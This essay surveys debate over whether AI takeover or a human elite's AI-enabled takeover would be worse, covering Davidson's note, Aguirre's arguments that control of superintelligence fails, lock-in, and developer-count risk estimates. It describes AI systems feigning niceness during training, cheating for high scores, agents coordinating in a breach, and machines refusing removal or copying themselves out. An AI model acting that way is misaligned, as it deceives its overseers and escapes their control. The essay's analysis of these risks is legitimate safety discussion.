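People would have about as little freedom under machines as under a small elite. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even superintelligent agents that did what people intended would probably bring about a kind of catastrophe, because they would leave people too little autonomy. A kindly elite would limit people's autonomy in much the same way.

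People disagree more about survival. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even an AGI whose goals differed from its makers' would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. But the argument is about agents that have some power over one another, and people might have very little power after full automation. A critic of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* expects people to end up with less than 1% of the world's income but still live well, and considers that acceptable.

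### Davidson on who would seize power

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, made the fullest comparison in a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He leans towards thinking that a person who used AI to seize control of the world would do more harm than an AI system that seized it.

He first compares an average person with an average AI system, and expects the AI system to behave better. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from them. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI system, and they can watch its actions and even its reasoning far more closely than society can watch a person.

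Experiments with older models give this some support. A commenter on the January version of the note quoted one in which GPT-3.5 played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. It cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In another experiment, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another. The games had no real stakes, so the results are weak evidence of how a machine would behave with the world at stake.

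The average AI system and the average person might never seize power, however. Suppose we score morality from 0 to 10. Of 100 AI systems, 90 score 9 and ten score 0. Of 100 people, 90 score 6 and ten score 3. The average is 8.1 for the AI systems and 5.7 for the people. But if only the ten worst in each group would ever seize power, an AI ruler would score 0 and a human ruler would score 3.

Davidson accepts that this effect makes AI takeover look worse, but thinks it is only moderately strong. Whether a system seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law and accepts correction, and training could fail to instill those traits while still making the system kind. If seizing power were unrelated to kindness, the AI ruler in the example would score 8.1 on average. In people, he expects seizing power to go with a lack of kindness, since someone who seizes control of the world is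 probably self-obsessed and quite possibly callous.

Davidson also thinks a machine is less likely than a person to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. He concedes that many cruel people act that way because it gets them something, and that a ruler who already has everything would gain less from cruelty.

He gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI system able to take over the world would probably avoid stupid and extremely harmful mistakes. A human ruler could also avoid them by following AI advice, but a ruler who always follows it has more or less handed over the decisions to the AI.

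Davidson's main doubt is about future training. Developers are running out of internet text, so they may train AI systems mostly on tasks such as programming, which software can score automatically. Such training rewards drives such as making steady progress and using resources well. A machine that cared mainly about these things might use the future for something that has almost no value to people. Davidson still expects such systems to keep some of the kindness that developers train into them.

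Davidson's comparison only partly fits Kaczynski's cases, because nobody in them has to seize power. Machines that people gradually come to rely on need not have whatever fault makes a system rebel, and heirs to a robot company need not be unusually ruthless. Both kinds of ruler would then be closer to the average, which in his view favours the machines.

### The case for a human ruler

Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, where many readers disagreed with him. One objected that the kind behaviour of today's AI systems is poor evidence of how a machine able to take over would behave, since such a machine would know that kindness earns rewards during training. In January 2025 Davidson wrote that AI systems "are only ever rewarded for being nice and helpful", but by May he had changed "being" to "appearing", which is closer to this objection.

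Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Davidson was right only if it is easy to give AI systems good values. Hubinger guessed that it would be easy enough if developers kept to training on text with a small amount of feedback. But he expected them to rely much more on rewarding results, as OpenAI had done with its model o1, and thought this would be harder to do safely. Christiano later warned that models increasingly cheat to get high scores, which suggests that Hubinger had reason to worry.

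Other readers argued that a human ruler would at least keep humanity alive. One pointed out that most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, concerns other people, so a tyrant who wants to be loved or feared needs people around him. Unlike extinction, even a terrible tyranny could later give way to something better.

Another commenter answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their cooperation, and that a tyrant might find AI companions funnier and more attractive than human ones. If so, he might get rid of nearly everyone. Some humans would still survive, including the tyrant, but that is little comfort to anyone outside his circle. The case for preferring a human ruler to rule by machines is therefore stronger for people who care most about the survival of the species than for people who care most about their own families.

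Keeping people in charge also lets them change their minds. A government can wait a century before handing control to machines, but it may be unable to take control back afterward. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving machines most high-stakes decisions anyway, once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These machines would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities, which Bentham's Bulldog considers much better than fixing today's values in place.

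A reader of Davidson's note suggested a compromise in which an AI system would govern for a fixed term, after which people could replace it with another or end the arrangement. This would be reversible in practice only if somebody could remove an AI government that refused to leave.

The replies make a strong case that humanity is more likely to survive under a human ruler, but they don't show that the ruler would treat people well. Machines are probably more likely than people to kill everyone through indifference, but probably less likely to make others suffer on purpose. Someone who thinks life under a sadist is worse than no life could reasonably agree with Davidson.

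### Which danger deserves more attention

The economist Kaushik Basu (2026), formerly of the World Bank, warns that if a few thousand people controlled AGI, even today's millionaires could end up in an underclass. He proposes limiting how much of the world's wealth any person or small group can hold. In an October 2026 column, he wrote that AI agents could turn against their makers, but that "a more realistic scenario" was a few very rich people using AI to set up a global police state like North Korea. He wants a special tax on their wealth.

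Basu doesn't explain why he thinks rule by a small elite is more realistic than rule by machines. The obvious reason, that people have often seized power and machines never have, relies on the past to predict the future. The same column warns against this by retelling Bertrand Russell's story of the chicken that trusts the farmer until the morning he wrings its neck. Current inequality is a better argument. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, points out that AI is arriving when wealth and political influence are already extremely unequal, and expects this to make AI's harms worse.

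James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that talk of machine rule itself helps the powerful. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it. In his view, the warnings make them look like humanity's indispensable guardians and draw attention away from harm that AI already does, for example to warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, similarly criticizes such talk for making the industry's present course seem inevitable.

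O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's board, which tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop their concern for humanity when it conflicts with profit. If he is right, this is also a reason to fear the machines, because such a company is more likely to release something it can't control.

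A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. O'Sullivan also wrote that superintelligence "remains theoretical", which is still correct. But in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents coordinated in the breach of Hugging Face, so loss of control over weaker systems is no longer only hypothetical.

#### The case that machines come first

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks that the people who build superintelligence would lose control along with everybody else. In *Control Inversion*, he argues that meaningful control requires people to be able to do five things:

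- understand the system
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour
- overrule its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

Aguirre considers this level of control over superintelligence essentially unattainable. People who tried to restrain such a system would eventually lose, whatever restrictions they began with, because it would be faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. An elite that expected superintelligence to make it all-powerful would therefore be mistaken.

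Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, thinks control would fail even if a superintelligent system shared its owner's aims. He writes that such systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. At 200 times human speed, a machine would do more than two months of thinking while its owner spent an eight-hour day on one proposal. The owner could either make the machine wait, and fall behind his rivals, or approve something he hadn't understood.

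*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong post, gives historical support for Aguirre's view. When a more capable group has entered a territory, it has often reorganised it to suit itself, and the weaker group could not undo the changes. But those newcomers arrived with their own aims, whereas developers have some influence over the goals of machines. Aguirre's first argument is also weaker if a machine's goal is to obey, since it would then have no reason to fight its owner.

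O'Sullivan's suspicion doesn't fit Aguirre well. Aguirre's Future of Life Institute campaigns to prohibit superintelligence for now, which would be unlikely to enrich the companies building it.

Basu and Aguirre could both be right, but about different machines. An elite might use machines about as capable as people to dominate everyone else, because it could still check much of what the machines did. It would be far more likely to lose control of machines that were much more capable than people. If so, elite control would come first but would last only until somebody built superintelligence. If machines went from the first level of capability to the second in months, the elite might never have time to establish itself.

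### Whether one case turns into the other

An elite that can't judge its machines' decisions comes to depend on the machines, just as a whole society can, and a small elite has fewer people to judge them. Suppose an elite has 1,000 people who each review 20 decisions a day, and its machines make a billion important decisions a day. The elite reviews 0.002% of them. It can use other machines to review the rest, but then it depends on those machines.

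Rivalry within the elite would speed this up, for the same reason that competition pushes firms to delegate. One reader of Davidson's note doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the two kinds of takeover, because a person who took over would get information and make decisions largely through AI, and an AI system that took over would start out inside a human organisation.

Rule by machines seems less likely to lead to rule by an elite than the reverse. Machines with effective control would have to hand it to a few people, or somebody would have to find a way to command them. But before machines have control, progress in making them obey makes elite rule more likely, because obedient machines can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

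An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that machines become autonomous if they don't obey anyone, and that if they do obey, there is a 40% chance that a small elite ends up commanding them.

| Chance that machines obey | Machine autonomy | Elite control | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% | 54% |

Making machines more obedient nearly doubles the chance of elite control here, but it also nearly doubles the chance of avoiding both outcomes. It would do more harm than good only if elite control were more than two and a half times as bad as machine autonomy. Even someone who agrees with Davidson that a human ruler would be somewhat worse should therefore still want obedient machines, and should also work to reduce the 40% chance that obedient machines lead to elite control.

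### Central control or dispersal

If one organisation builds all the most advanced machines, it can take its time and inspectors have only one place to watch, but whoever runs that organisation could rule the world. If many organisations build them, each can resist the others, but any one of them might lose control of its machines.

Basu favours dispersal, at least between countries. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war, the United States, did so when no other country had them, and he thinks restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and others acquired them. He suggests the same may be true of AI. The example is weaker than it sounds, since the United States used no more bombs after the first month of its four-year monopoly. Unlike AI, nuclear weapons also carry no risk of seizing power from the country that acquires them.

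Suppose each developer has a 3% chance of losing control of its machines, and a 20% chance of being willing to seize power. One developer can seize power alone if it has no rivals. Otherwise, more than half of the developers have to be willing. If their chances are independent, the risks are:

| Number of developers | At least one loses control | Enough are willing to seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 20% |
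| 3 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 6% |
| 9 | 24% | 2% |

With these numbers, three developers are safer than one or nine. Real developers, however, would affect one another. Rivalry might make them hurry, raising each one's chance of losing control above 3%, but one developer's machines might also help contain another's. The best number could be quite different, and nobody knows the true risks well enough to calculate it.

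Some measures avoid the trade-off. Inspectors who search AI systems for hidden aims might find both a machine's own plans and a secret loyalty planted by an engineer. Better protection against theft helps with both dangers, because a well-guarded model is harder for a criminal to steal and less able to copy itself elsewhere. One of Davidson's readers thought his argument was mainly a reason to improve such protection, since anyone able and willing to rob an AI company would probably make a bad ruler.

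Several countries could also run a single project together and require a majority vote for anything dangerous. There would then be only one set of machines that could go wrong, and no country could use it against the others. However, the countries could still join together against their own citizens, and whoever physically held the computers might ignore the vote.

### How either case could become permanent

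The argument that people might outlast a human tyrant relies on history, in which every tyranny that ended did so partly because of human weakness. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove this cause, and that it would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen aim for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The paper doesn't claim that anyone is likely to build one.

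| How past regimes ended | What AGI could change |
|---|---|
| Foreign enemies defeated them | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Leaders died and successors changed course | Machines do not age, and medicine might stop rulers from ageing |
| New technology spread new values | A dominant power could keep its position through such changes, or halt them |
| Supporters changed sides or people revolted | Loyal machines could replace the supporters and outnumber the rebels |

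Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Finnveden and colleagues also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that succession matters less in general, since the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years if nobody aged. Longer lives would therefore not be enough to make tyranny permanent; rulers would also have to prevent coups and defeat.

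The machines' aims would also have to stay the same. An institution could store copies of the original AI systems, restart several of them for difficult questions, and have them vote. If each of three copies makes a random mistake 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting would not correct a fault that all the copies share. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about this part of their argument, because an AI system that keeps learning might gradually change its values, but they think an institution could probably prevent that if it wanted to. Holden Karnofsky, who has also argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, calls his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy" in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*.

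Elite control could become permanent in this way only if somebody found a way to make machines reliably obey. Autonomous machines could keep people powerless without that, even if the machines' aims changed every century, as long as they stayed more capable than people. Lasting exclusion is therefore easier to reach under autonomous machines, although a human tyrant with obedient machines could exclude people just as completely.

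A regime could last for a very long time without its rulers aiming for that. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up technological and political change so much that rulers might need far more stability than regimes have today just to stay safe for their own lifetimes. Once they had achieved that, making the regime last much longer might take little extra effort. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If better surveillance and more loyal machines cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, that rises to about 6,900 years.

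The same methods could protect a better arrangement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be good to have institutions that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Machines would then guard the elections and leave all other decisions to voters.
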